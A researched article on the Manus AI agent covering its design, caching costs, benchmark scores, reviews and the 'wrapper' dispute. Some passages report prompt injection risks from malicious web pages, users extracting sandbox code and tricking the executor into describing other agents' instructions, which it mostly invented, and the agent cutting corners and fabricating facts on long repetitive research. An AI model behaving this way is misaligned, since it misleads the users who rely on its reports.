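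Manus was not the first general agent, if the term means an agent intended for any task on a computer. In 2023, AutoGPT accepted any goal a user typed. Anthropic's computer use could in principle operate any program with a screen, and Operator almost any website. An AI specialist in Shanghai told Jiemian News that the technical barrier was not particularly high and that similar ideas had been around since AutoGPT. VentureBeat's *What you need to know about Manus* described what Manus aimed to offer as similar to Deep Research, Operator and computer use.

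A defender of the claim could answer that AutoGPT barely worked, and that the title should go to the first general agent that did. Ball's essay comes closest to supporting this. He argued that existing models were already good enough to do what Manus did, but that nobody he knew of had shown this publicly. He rated Manus the best general-purpose agent of its kind he had tried, though he wrote that he had never used a good one. Manus lost track of one of his tasks and got stuck in an endless loop on another.

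The only standard Ji offered for calling Manus the first agent that works was GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. Manus's higher score showed that it was better at those questions than the other systems on the company's own chart, but it didn't show that Manus was the first of its kind, since Deep Research and the earlier systems on the chart already had GAIA scores.

Others took the claim to be about autonomy. Live Science's *China's Manus AI 'agent' could be our 1st glimpse* explained "general AI agent" as a degree of autonomy that current models lacked. On this reading the claim is false, because Deep Research already worked alone for up to half an hour, and AutoGPT had a setting that turned off its requests for approval. Manus was not fully autonomous either. Yong Qian, a company founder who tried it, told Fortune that it asked questions when it needed new commands. This is sensible,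 since an agent that doesn't ask might spend an hour on the wrong task.

Xataka On made nearly the opposite objection, arguing that Manus was a deep research tool and not an agent. Many of the examples people shared were research reports, but Manus chose its own steps in producing them, which is enough to make it an agent. It could also write and run software.

A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. According to Sacra, Manus was the first consumer product to combine web browsing, deep research and 29 outside tools and integrations. Deep Research could not fill in a form on a website, and Operator had no environment for running code. Devin had both a browser and a command line, but Cognition sold it to programmers.

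In March, most consumers could only join a waiting list for Manus, so the description "for consumers" became accurate only on 13 May, when anyone could register. That was still two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent.

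## How Manus carries out a task

In spring 2025, Manus took about 15 minutes to produce the Llama 4 report for United Nations University, which was also its average time per task that April. The agent spends that time in a loop of calling tools and processing the results. In his July 2025 essay on context engineering, Ji wrote that a typical task needed around 50 tool calls.

### From instruction to delivery

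According to E2B, a user's instruction first goes to a planner, an agent that breaks it into smaller tasks. For the Llama 4 report, the tasks might have been to collect the objections to Meta's approach, check what people had found about the test results, look up how to get each model, and write everything up. An executor, the only agent that exchanges messages with the user, then does the work.

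Before the first action, the executor's context contains instructions from Manus's developers, a definition of each tool, the user's request and the plan. Each definition gives the tool's name, purpose and required inputs. The model uses this context to write a tool call, such as a web search for criticism of Llama 4's test results. Software runs the search on the virtual computer and adds the call and the resulting list of pages, which Ji calls an observation, to the end of the context. The next tool call might open one of the pages.

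Other actions follow the same pattern. The model can scroll through a page in the browser, save its images, edit a file or run a command. If the model writes a program, the virtual computer runs it and the model reads the output. In heise online's tests, Manus also installed the extra software that its programs needed. When only the user can complete a step, such as entering a password or proving to a website that they are human, Manus can pause the virtual computer and resume afterwards.

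The loop ends when the model sends the user a message with the finished files or the address of a website it has put online. If the user replies with a correction, Manus adds it to the end of the same context and starts the loop again, which is how the United Nations University writer got the missing citations.

Each task has its own virtual computer. Manus explained in January 2026 that this computer stores the user's uploads, the files Manus makes and any access keys needed for outside services. It goes to sleep when idle and wakes with the same files when the user returns. Manus may delete it after 7 days of sleep, or 21 days for Pro subscribers. If the user returns after that, Manus sets up a new one and restores the uploads and finished work, but not the temporary files or intermediate code.

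The team first tried Docker, a tool that isolates programs but lets them share the host machine's operating system. Docker took 10 to 20 seconds to start, and the team wanted a complete operating system in which the agent could install whatever it needed. E2B's virtual computers start in about 150 milliseconds. The agent has full control of the machine, and if it erases the disk, Manus replaces the computer and continues the task.

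This isolation protects Manus and its other customers. It protects the user less, because the machine holding their files and keys is connected to the internet and open to prompt injection from malicious web pages. In an October 2025 conversation with Lance Martin of LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, Ji said that Manus checks outgoing traffic to stop access keys from leaving and asks the user to approve sensitive actions or take over (*Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*). He thought a company that only builds applications could not fully solve the problem of malicious pages, and he was working with Anthropic and Google on protections in the models themselves.

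### The models at launch

The launch video said only that Manus ran on several models. A user of X called Jian asked Manus for the code that ran in its sandbox, and it gave him the code. The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) reported that Jian found signs of Claude Sonnet with 29 tools, and of Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a web browser. Ji confirmed the general design. He said the code was only lightly disguised because it only received commands from the agents, and he named the models as Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen that his team had trained further.

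The "v1" is surprising because newer models were available. Anthropic had released v1 in June 2024 and an improved version, which introduced computer use, in October. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been available since February, but Ji's team was still testing it. When Manus launched in March, its main model was therefore more than eight months old, which supports Ball's view that existing models were already good enough for such an agent.

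Ji also told X users that the executor could not see the inner workings of the planner or of a third agent, which handled knowledge. This kept the executor's context short. It also meant that when people tricked the executor into describing the other agents' instructions, it mostly made them up.

As Ji described it that October, the knowledge agent reads the conversation and picks out things worth remembering, such as a user's wish to receive every result as an Excel file. Manus then shows the user what it has learned and stores it only if the user agrees.

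### Keeping the context cheap to reread

Ji's essay explains what his team had built around these models, so it is also useful evidence on whether Manus was just a wrapper. It gives prices and a few averages but doesn't compare Manus with and without each technique. Ji said the techniques had worked for his team and did not claim they were universal.

He wrote that if he could choose only one measure of an agent in commercial use, it would be the share of its input that comes from the KV-cache. Manus's models processed about 100 input tokens for every token they generated, and most of that input was text they had already processed.

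The cache stores keys and values, two lists of numbers that a language model computes for every token in each of its layers. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to work out which earlier tokens matter and then draws on their values. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same when someone adds text at the end. The company running the model can therefore reuse them instead of computing them again. But if one token changes, the stored keys and values from that token onward can't be reused.

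At the time of the essay, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet, but only $0.30 for tokens from the cache. A simple example shows how much this matters to an agent. Suppose a task starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, each step adds 1,000 tokens, and the task takes 50 steps. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements from Manus. The model reads 5,000 tokens before its first action, 6,000 before its second and 54,000 before its last. The total is

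50 × 5,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 1,475,000 input tokens.

Only 54,000 of these are new when the model reads them, and the other 1,421,000 are repeats.

| | Input tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cache | 1,475,000 | $3.00 | $4.43 |
| With the cache: new text | 54,000 | $3.00 | $0.16 |
| With the cache: repeated text | 1,421,000 | $0.30 | $0.43 |
| With the cache: total | 1,475,000 | | $0.59 |

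The full bill would be a little higher because, at Ji's ratio, the model would also write 14,750 tokens, which cost about 22 cents at Claude Sonnet's output price of $15 per million. Anthropic also charged 25% more than the normal input price for tokens it put into the cache, which adds about 4 cents. The total is roughly 85 cents with the cache and $4.65 without it. The average of $2 per task that The Information reported in March 2025 lies between the two, though real tasks varied widely and many web pages are far longer than 1,000 tokens.

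Longer tasks make the cache more valuable. At 100 steps the same example costs $16.35 in input without the cache and $1.92 with it.

To get the lower price, a developer has to keep the beginning of the context exactly the same. A common mistake is to put the current time, to the second, at the top of the instructions to give the model the time. The text then differs from the stored version almost from the start, so nearly all of it costs the full price again.

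For the same reason, Manus only adds to the end of its context and avoids editing earlier actions or results. Earlier text can still change by accident, because many programming languages do not guarantee the order in which they write out a record's fields. A program may send the same search result with its fields in a different order the second time, and the cache will no longer match. Some providers also require the developer to mark how much of the text to store, and stored text expires after a while.

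Tests by imec, a Belgian research centre for chips and digital technology, support Ji's concern about cost. The tests compared several harnesses, the software that runs the loop around a model. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* reports that solving one programming task cost between $0.35 and $0.70, depending on the combination of harness and model, and that caching errors could greatly affect the bill.

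Caching was also the reason Ji gave in October 2025 for no longer using any openly available models, including Qwen. Such models are free to download, but a company that runs them has to build its own cache across many machines, which he said was very hard to do with open-source software. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had good caches, so their expensive models could cost less overall than a free one for an agent that reads far more than it writes.

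By then Manus was choosing among these companies' models depending on the job. Ji preferred Claude for programming, Google's Gemini for images and other media, and OpenAI's models for difficult mathematics and reasoning. Switching models in the middle of a task requires extra computation, because the new model has nothing cached and must process the whole context from the beginning.

### Choosing among tools

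A model with too many tools is more likely to pick the wrong one or take more steps than it needs. The problem grew with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic that lets developers connect outside services to a model. Ji warned that if users could add their own tools, someone would eventually add hundreds.

Manus tried to solve this by showing the model only the tools it needed at the moment, but ran into two problems. First, tool definitions are near the front of the context, so adding or removing one invalidates the cache for everything that follows. In the example above, a change just before step 25 would make the model read 29,000 tokens at full price, raising the input cost of that step from 1.1 cents to 8.7. Second, when the model's earlier actions referred to tools that no longer had a definition, it sometimes wrote calls in the wrong format or invented tools.

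Manus therefore keeps all the tool definitions in the model's context and blocks the unwanted tools when the model chooses one. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and these scores determine the tokens' probabilities. Masking a token lowers its score so far that the model cannot choose it. If the software masks the tokens that would begin a tool's name, the model still reads the tool's definition but cannot call the tool.

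A company that rents its models can get much the same effect by writing the start of the model's reply, which many providers allow. If the software supplies only the opening of a reply, the model can either answer the user or call a tool. If the software also supplies the marker that begins a tool call, the model has to call a tool. If it then adds "browser_", the model has to choose a browser tool. This is why the names of Manus's browser tools all start with "browser_" and the names of its command-line tools all start with "shell_". The software around the model decides which restriction applies. When the user sends a new message, for example, Manus has to reply before it does anything else.

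Masked tools still take up space in the context, and by October 2025 Ji was shortening the list. Zhang had counted 27 tools and Jian 29, but Ji now spoke of 10 or 20 basic functions for tasks such as reading files, running commands, searching the web and operating the browser. The team had moved everything else to the virtual computer. If Manus needs to convert a file or turn speech into text, it runs a command that starts a program already installed there, and it can get instructions from the program. Manus reaches MCP tools in the same way, so a user can add them without changing the list at the front of the context.

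For jobs with a lot of data, the model writes a Python script. To analyse a year of share prices, for example, the script can fetch the figures from a data service that Manus has already paid for, do the calculation and return only the result, so the model doesn't have to read the individual prices.

The team also tried having the model write code for every action, an approach known as CodeAct. They found it too unreliable to use on its own, because software can force a tool call, but not a free-form program, into the right format. Manus now uses code where that reduces how much the model has to read, and ordinary tool calls elsewhere.

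### Files as memory

In July 2025 the leading models could take in 128,000 tokens or more, but an agent that reads web pages and PDF files can use that up quickly. Models also tend to get worse well before they reach their limits. That October, Ji said that models with room for a million tokens often began to repeat themselves, slow down and give worse answers at around 200,000. Even with a cache, every extra token adds to the cost.

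Many agents deal with this by cutting or summarising the older parts of the context. Ji objected that nobody can know which observation will matter ten steps later. Manus tries to remove only what it can recover. It can drop the text of a web page from the context if it keeps the address, or the contents of a document if it keeps the file's location on the virtual computer. When Manus was writing about Llama 4, it could have dropped a long forum discussion and reopened it when it needed to check a claim. An address is less reliable than a saved file, however, because the page may change or disappear.

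By October the team had turned this into a two-stage procedure. When the context approaches a limit of somewhere between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, the software shortens perhaps the oldest half of the tool calls and their results. For example, a call that wrote a file keeps the file's location but loses its contents. The newer calls stay complete because the model imitates the calls in its context and might otherwise start writing calls with parts missing.

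When several rounds of shortening have left little to remove, a model writes a summary by filling in a form with fields for the user's goal, the files the agent has changed and the point it has reached. Ji's team found this more reliable than letting the model write freely. The software may save the full text to a log file before the model writes the summary, so that the agent can still search it.

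Both stages break the rule against editing earlier text, so the model has to process everything after the change again at full price. It therefore makes sense to shorten a lot of text at once, and only when the context is getting too long.

In spring 2025, the tester for heise online saw Manus use its file system as memory. Manus sometimes stopped after complex questions with a message that it had exceeded the context size. In at least one case, the tester opened a new task, and Manus fetched the files from the old task's sandbox and continued.

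In another of the tester's attempts, a program file that Manus was writing contained the note "To save on context only part of this file has been shown". The tester suspected overloaded servers, but the note reads more like a message from the file viewer to the model. More likely, the model saw a shortened version of the file and copied the note along with the code.

### Plans, errors and repetition

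The to-do list the United Nations University writer watched was a file called todo.md, which Manus rewrote as it finished each item. Ji explained that the list was meant to help the model. After 30 or 40 steps, the user's request is far back in the context, and language models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long text. Rewriting the list, which Ji called recitation, put the plan at the end, where the model was less likely to overlook it.

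It worked, but Ji said in the October webinar that updating the list had taken up perhaps a third of the actions in some tasks in March and April.

The version of Manus that Ji described that autumn no longer used the file. A separate planning agent managed the plan, and the executor called the planning agent like any other tool. Manus already had a planner at launch, but now the planner also tracked progress. Ji valued having an agent with a different perspective review the work, and that agent could run on a different model from the executor.

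When Manus 1.5 came out on 16 October 2025, the company said that the average task took just under 4 minutes, down from 15 in April. Fewer wasted steps may explain part of the improvement, but the average would also have fallen if users had started asking for simpler tasks.

Agents also make many errors. Ji advised developers to keep failed commands and their error messages in the context rather than delete them and let the model try again, because without evidence that a command had failed, the model might well repeat it. The error message can also help the model fix the problem. If a program fails because a piece of software is missing, for example, the message usually names that software, and the model can install it in the next step.

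This helps only if something shows that there was an error. A false claim from a Reddit post produces no error message.

The last technique in Ji's essay deals with repetition. Developers often put a few worked examples in a model's context so that it will follow their pattern, a method called few-shot prompting. A long task can have the same effect by accident. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 CVs, its context filled with nearly identical actions, and it often began to repeat them. It might then treat the next applicant like the previous ones without looking properly, or make up details.

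Manus breaks up repetition by adding small variations to the text, such as changes in wording, layout or order. This is compatible with the advice about the cache, which depends on the text staying the same, as long as the software varies each entry only when first adding it and then leaves it unchanged.

### Wide Research

Variation only partly solves the problem of long, repetitive jobs. Manus' *Wide Research*, published in October 2025, describes what happened when one agent had to research many similar things, such as 50 competing companies. The first five entries were accurate, the next few became more generic, and from about the ninth the model started inventing facts in the same confident style. Manus gave no test results for this threshold, which must depend on the model and on how much there is to read about each company. But an agent that follows patterns and has an overfull context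 could easily fail this way.

On 31 July 2025 the company released a feature, also called Wide Research, in which a main agent splits a request into independent parts and starts a sub-agent for each. The sub-agents all work at the same time, and each begins with an empty context. They do not communicate with one another, but report to the main agent, which combines their findings. VentureBeat reported that more than 100 sub-agents could work on one task at once.

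Every sub-agent in Wide Research is a complete, general-purpose copy of Manus, according to Manus' *Introducing Wide Research*, whereas many other multi-agent systems give agents office roles such as manager, designer and programmer. Ji thought companies divide work by role because of human limits, and saw little reason to copy this in software. He also agreed with Cognition, the maker of Devin, that keeping many agents informed about each other's work is a nightmare. Wide Research mostly avoids this problem because its sub-agents have nothing to coordinate.

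He said the harder problem was getting results back in a usable form. The main agent first defines the fields that each sub-agent must fill in, such as a company's name, price and number of customers. Each sub-agent submits its answer through a special tool, and the software forces the answer into that format so the main agent can put all the answers in one spreadsheet. Ji's team called the method "agentic map reduce", after a way of dividing a large calculation among many computers and combining the results.

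Ji, the company's chief scientist, said that the main agent could pass files to its sub-agents because they shared its sandbox, but the company said in its October article that each sub-agent has its own complete virtual machine. The design may have changed between the two accounts, or the machines may share some storage.

Splitting a job can also save tokens, because no agent has to reread the work of the others. With the numbers from the caching example, one agent that researches five items in 50 steps reads 1,475,000 tokens. Five agents that take 10 steps each read 95,000 tokens apiece, or 475,000 together, and the cost with caching falls from 59 cents to 33. These figures leave out the work of dividing the job and merging the results, and the five agents might all look up the same background. Manus advised against using the feature for fewer than ten items, where a single agent is cheaper.

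The October article oversold the feature in places. It claimed that the work of processing a long context grows exponentially with its length, but the most demanding part grows roughly with the square of the length. It also promised that one sub-agent's error would not spread to the others. That is true if a sub-agent invents a price, for example, but if the main agent writes unclear instructions, all 50 sub-agents may misunderstand them in the same way.

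Wide Research is no use for tasks where each step depends on the one before, such as debugging a program. At first only Pro subscribers could use it, but Manus opened it to all subscribers when the October article came out.

### The harness of Manus 2.0

Ji's team had rebuilt the software around the models four times by July 2025 and five times by October. Ji called their method "Stochastic Graduate Descent", a pun on the mathematical procedure for training models, because it consisted largely of guessing and trying things out. He said the biggest improvements since the launch had all come from simplifying the system and trusting the model a little more.

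The team tested whether a design would last by keeping the software the same and replacing a weaker model with a stronger one. If Manus improved a lot, the design could probably make good use of future models, but if it hardly improved, the software was presumably holding the model back.

On 28 September 2026, four weeks after it became independent again, the company released Manus 2.0 with a new harness called Cascade. Cascade starts each project with a small set of tools and adds specialised ones, such as those for editing video, only when the work needs them. *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's figures from one tested setup, in which Cascade used 23.2 percent fewer tokens, took 28.2 percent less time and cost 32 percent less to run than the previous system.

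The cost fell proportionally more than the number of tokens, so each token became about 11 percent cheaper on average. Better use of the cache, cheaper models for the easier steps, or less time on the virtual computer could explain this. A saving of this size is believable, since imec found that costs differed twofold between combinations of harness and model. But the company chose the setup, and savings on one kind of task may not carry over to others. Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, said only that the token savings applied to some tasks.

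Adding tools in the middle of a project need not invalidate the cache, although it seems to go against Ji's July 2025 advice. The cache can stay valid if the new instructions go at the end of the context, or if the tools are programs on the virtual computer, as in the design Ji described that October.

Manus can also work in more places than it could at launch. In March 2026 it gained access to the user's own computer because, according to Manus' *Introducing My Computer*, people do their most important work there. Users can now also buy Cloud Computer for programs that have to run day and night, such as an online game server. Manus' *What is the Cloud Computer?* explains that Cloud Computer stays on after the task is finished, unlike the temporary sandbox.

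Manus normally picks a model for each part of a task, but Manus Flex, also added in September 2026, lets users connect an account with another model provider. According to the announcement, reprinted in Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026), the provider bills the user directly for the model, while other services and infrastructure still use Manus credits.

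## What tests and reviewers found

Manus cited scores on a single benchmark, GAIA, to support its claim that it outperformed other agents. Journalists who got access in March 2025 tried it on everyday jobs and got more mixed results. That October, researchers published a test based on real freelance projects.

### The GAIA benchmark

By 2023 language models could pass professional exams but often failed at errands that most people would find easy. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, built a benchmark from such errands. The team, most of whom worked at Meta or Hugging Face, wrote 466 questions with the help of paid annotators. Many require a web search, and some come with a file, such as a spreadsheet or a photograph. There are three levels of difficulty, which roughly reflect how many steps and tools the annotators needed:

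- Level 1 takes up to five steps and at most one tool. One question asks how many people enrolled in a certain clinical trial of acne patients, according to the website of the American National Institutes of Health. The answer is 90.
- Level 2 takes about five to ten steps and several tools. One question comes with a photograph of a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the federal standard, as Wikipedia reported it in 2020. The system has to read the label, find the standard and calculate the difference. The answer is +4.6.
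- Level 3 can take any number of steps. One question starts from a picture of two astronauts that NASA featured in January 2006. The system has to identify the one who looks smaller, find the astronaut group he belonged to, and name the member of that group who spent the least time in space, with the number of minutes.

A program compares each answer with the correct one and allows only small differences in format. There is no partial credit, so a system that gets nine steps right and the tenth wrong scores nothing for that question. A correct answer gets full credit even if it was a guess.

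Two more annotators independently answered each question to make sure it had only one answer. About a third of the questions needed correction or removal. The team estimated that annotators answered 92 percent correctly and used this as the human score. People took about 6 minutes to answer one of the simplest questions and 17 for one of the most complex. GPT-4 scored 15 percent, even though the researchers had hand-picked the plugins that seemed best for each question. AutoGPT, which let GPT-4 choose its own tools, did badly even at level 1.

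Mialon and colleagues published the answers to about a third of the questions, now called the validation set, so that developers could check their systems. They kept the answers to the other 300 secret for a public leaderboard.

### Manus's scores at launch

The table shows the percentage scores that Manus displayed on its website at launch, beside those in OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). Manus's overall score is an average of its three scores, weighted by the number of questions at each level.

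| Level | Questions in validation set | Manus | Deep Research, one attempt | Deep Research, 64 attempts | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 86.5 | 74.3 | 78.7 | 67.9 |
| 2 | 86 | 70.1 | 69.1 | 73.2 | 67.4 |
| 3 | 26 | 57.7 | 47.6 | 58.0 | 42.3 |
| All | 165 | 73.4 | 67.4 | 72.6 | 63.6 |

Manus ran the test itself, with one attempt at each question. It used its standard mode and the same configuration its users got, although The Decoder noted that there was also a high-performance mode. The figures for Deep Research came from OpenAI's own announcement, according to a note under the chart, although eWeek's *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI’s?* reported that the team had measured Manus directly against OpenAI.

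OpenAI also ran Deep Research 64 times on each question and took the most common answer, but Manus left those scores off its chart. They put Deep Research ahead of Manus at levels 2 and 3, though still slightly behind overall. Leaving them out was reasonable, because few customers would pay for 64 attempts at the same question.

The chart also exaggerated Manus's lead because its axis started at 30 percent instead of zero, as The Decoder pointed out. At level 3, Manus's score was only 21 percent higher than Deep Research's, but its bar was 57 percent longer.

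Neither company said in its announcement which questions it had used, but both probably used the validation set. OpenAI's overall averages match the mix of levels in that set, and Manus's level 3 score matches 15 correct answers out of the set's 26 level 3 questions. *Tendem* (2026), a paper about a service that combines AI with human workers, also lists Manus at 73.4 percent, which is the average of Manus's scores under the validation set's mix of levels. Manus's level 1 score of 86.5 percent doesn't quite fit, because no whole number of correct answers out of the set's 53 level 1 questions gives that percentage. Forty-five out of 52 does, so Manus may have left out or reclassified a question.

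If both companies used the validation set, Manus answered about ten more of the 165 questions correctly than Deep Research did in a single attempt. Six or seven of those were at level 1, one at level 2, and two or three at level 3. The result supports the claim that Manus was better at the easy level 1 questions, but the two were practically equal at level 2. The ten-point gap at level 3 is weak evidence because each question there is worth almost four percentage points.

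An agent's results normally vary somewhat between runs. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes another company's agent that attempted all the level 1 questions four times. It got 44 right once and 43 right three times, but even the two most similar runs had different results on five questions. If Manus varied about as much, luck could easily explain a lead of one question but not a lead of six.

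### Leaked answers and altered questions

A more serious problem is that the validation answers are public, and an agent with a web browser might come across them. OpenAI found that the answers had "widely leaked online" and blocked several websites before testing Deep Research. Manus did not mention a similar precaution beside its scores. There is no evidence that its agent looked up any answers, but the score cannot rule this out because GAIA's scoring program checks only the final answer. The Decoder considered the claim hard to verify because the company had revealed so little about its technology.

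The company behind *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* searched the stored record of every run by its own agent for addresses of websites known to carry GAIA answers, and re-graded 803 runs with the official scoring program. As a result, it withdrew the 77.6 percent score it had reported earlier.

A system can also do better on familiar questions than on similar new ones. In *Agent Behavior as Code*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) slightly changed the validation questions so that they had new answers. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 76.4 percent on the originals and 59.5 percent on the altered versions. Part of the drop may come from mistakes in the new answer key, because another AI system wrote it and people checked only some of the answers. Qi and colleagues did not test Manus, but their result is a reason to treat any score on the public questions as a generous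 estimate of a system's ability.

Even a clean GAIA score would leave out much of what Manus was supposed to do. GAIA requires no action on a website beyond clicking, so it does not test whether an agent can upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting. Its questions are all in English and are detailed enough to have only one right answer, though Mialon and colleagues acknowledged that a real user would usually ask something vaguer. None of the three tasks in Manus's launch video had a single short answer, and GAIA does not measure whether a ranking of job applicants is fair or a report on flats is useful.

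GAIA no longer separates the best agents from one another. The top score on the secret questions in Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* is 93.4 percent, slightly above the human score, from a system submitted in June 2026 that combines several models. Hugging Face has closed the leaderboard for the validation set because it was "no longer informative". Hugging Face introduced a harder successor in September 2025, and *Gaia2 and ARE*, the paper that presented it, already described search as close to solved by the best models. A score of 73 percent was very good in March 2025 but would be unremarkable today.

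### Hands-on tests

TechCrunch, an American technology news site, tried Manus within days of the launch on a kind of task that GAIA doesn't test. Its reporter asked for a fried chicken sandwich from a highly rated fast-food restaurant that would deliver to him. Manus crashed after about ten minutes. On a second attempt it found a suitable sandwich, but it could not place the order or give him a checkout link.

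He then asked it to book a business-class flight from New York to Japan, looking for a good price and flexible dates. Manus returned links to airlines and fare-comparison sites, some of which did not work. BGR, another technology site, reported that Manus then failed to reserve a table at a restaurant, and that when he asked it to build a game inspired by the Japanese comic *Naruto*, it stopped with an error after half an hour.

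BGR's writer would have expected an agent to fail at building a game from scratch, but thought booking a table should be very simple. The writer remembered OpenAI's demonstration of Operator going much more smoothly. That comparison favours Operator, since a company can choose and rehearse the tasks it demonstrates.

Manus told TechCrunch that the closed test was meant to stress the system and find its faults. The shortage of servers could well explain the crash and perhaps the error in the game, but not why Manus found the sandwich and then could not buy it. A purchase usually requires an account and a means of payment, and many websites try to block automated visitors. Manus could hand control to the user for such steps, but the user would then save little effort in ordering a sandwich.

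TechFinitive cited the failed order as a reason not to let an agent put down a deposit on a Manhattan penthouse. The launch video had shown Manus only comparing homes, so the criticism fits the publicity around Manus better than the demonstration. But Ji had told viewers that Manus delivers results where other systems stop at ideas, and for three of TechCrunch's four tasks the result would have been a booking or an order.

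MIT Technology Review gave Manus three research tasks, which suited it better. The reviewer first asked for a list of notable reporters who cover technology in China. Manus returned five names and five honourable mentions, but described notable work for only some of them. When she asked why, it replied that it had been trying to speed up the research. She insisted on a thorough list, and it produced 30 names, with each person's employer and best-known articles.

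The second task was to find a two-bedroom flat in New York with a large kitchen and some outdoor space, within a short walk of a major train station. Manus took "outdoor space" to mean a private balcony or terrace and left out flats without one. After the reviewer explained what she wanted, it made a broader list and sorted the flats into groups such as best value. This took less than half an hour, compared with more than an hour for the list of reporters.

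For the third and largest task, she asked Manus to nominate 50 people for Innovators Under 35, the magazine's annual prize list, on which Ji appeared later that year. After three hours, Manus had written full profiles of only three. After she prompted it again, it supplied all 50 names, but people from certain universities and fields were heavily overrepresented. She gave up after a warning that performance might decline if she kept adding text.

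The reviewer compared Manus to a bright intern who sometimes misunderstands and cuts corners, but improves with detailed instructions. She also found that it failed more often than Deep Research. The writer at United Nations University had a similar experience, needing two follow-up requests to get proper citations. In both cases, the first version looked finished but had gaps that only someone who knew enough about the subject would notice.

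These tests only partly support Ji's claim, reported in Fortune, that Manus was "truly autonomous". Manus worked for long periods without supervision, but its best results in the tests came after a person had read the first attempt and sent it back. Its first attempt at the 50 nominations, for example, was poor.

Dean Ball rated Manus above every similar agent he had tried, while Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke, called it half-finished. Both can be right, because the agents Ball compared it with were also unreliable. In his post for the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball called his conclusion tentative because he had tried only a couple of prompts himself and had otherwise relied on results that other people had shared.

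These reviews cover perhaps a dozen tasks, too few to give a success rate, and most were tried only once, on overloaded servers. The finding that Manus did better at research than at transactions is still believable, because it fits the limits of GAIA and the experience of the blogger who got a full holiday plan from Manus but no bookings.

### The Remote Labor Index

The most demanding independent test of Manus came seven months after these reviews. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how much paid freelance work AI agents could do from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, ran the study.

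Most of the projects are past jobs that the researchers bought from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each of the 240 projects consists of the original instructions, any files needed for the work, and the freelancer's finished product. They cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few much larger ones raised the averages to about 29 hours and $633.

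An agent received the instructions and files and had to return a finished product. Trained evaluators compared the product with the freelancer's version and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They used no checklist, because in earlier trials a design could meet every item on one and still be unprofessional. Three evaluators judged each product, and the majority decided. They spent an average of 11 minutes on each judgement and agreed 94 percent of the time.

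The automation rate is the share of projects that an agent completed at least as well as the freelancer. Manus came first with 2.5 percent. The table also shows the whole number of projects, out of 240, that matches each published rate.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects | Value of those projects | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | 468 |
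| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | 436 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 | 411 |

Manus therefore beat Grok 4 by a single project, too small a margin to show that it is better. It earned a little over 1 percent of the $143,991 that all the projects were worth. Its six successes were worth about $290 each, less than half the average, which suggests that they were among the smaller jobs.

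The Elo ratings are better evidence that Manus was ahead. Evaluators compared two agents' work side by side and decided which was closer to completing the project, so the ratings also reflect differences between failed attempts. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. Manus's 41-point lead over Grok 4 was modest, meaning that evaluators would prefer its work in about 56 percent of comparisons. Both agents were far below the human freelancers, whose rating was set at 1,000.

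Mazeika and colleagues also grouped the reasons for rejection across all the agents. They judged 46 percent of the products poor in quality and 36 percent incomplete, and 18 percent had corrupted or unusable files. One product could have several faults. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. The successes included sound effects for a video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts. Many failures happened because the agents could not look at or listen to their own work well enough to notice its faults.

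Manus had reported a score of 73 percent on GAIA, but it scored only 2.5 percent on freelance projects. Most GAIA questions take a person a few minutes and have a one-line answer, while the typical freelance project takes more than a day's work and has to satisfy the client. The index leaves out some work at which agents might do better or worse, such as jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Web research and writing, at which Manus was relatively strong, make up only a small part of the index.

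Within eight months of the original paper, the Center for AI Safety published an update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, in which Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent, more than six times Manus's leading score in the original. Better models are probably the main reason, but the update also used stronger harnesses, the software around the models.

### The wrapper dispute

Critics called Manus a wrapper as soon as Jian, the X user who had obtained its sandbox code, revealed its components. They thought Manus had added little except a good video, since anyone could pay to use Claude or download Browser Use, and even the company's own models were adapted from Qwen.

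Ji did not dispute which components Manus was built from. According to The Decoder, he replied that Manus relied heavily on open-source technology and would not exist without it, and that the company planned to release some of its own work in return. ZenML, which makes software for developing AI systems, summarised the company's defence as being that the best models could already think but lacked the means to act. Manus supplied a computer, tools, a way of managing long tasks and an interface for people who do not program.

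Critics had a better case on disclosure, because the company named its models only after Jian had found Claude. On 9 March The Decoder inferred from the two performance modes that Manus probably used a reasoning model, like the one in Operator. The next day Ji named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. People who believed that a Chinese company had trained a rival to OpenAI's best systems were wrong, and the company could have prevented this misunderstanding by naming the models in the video.

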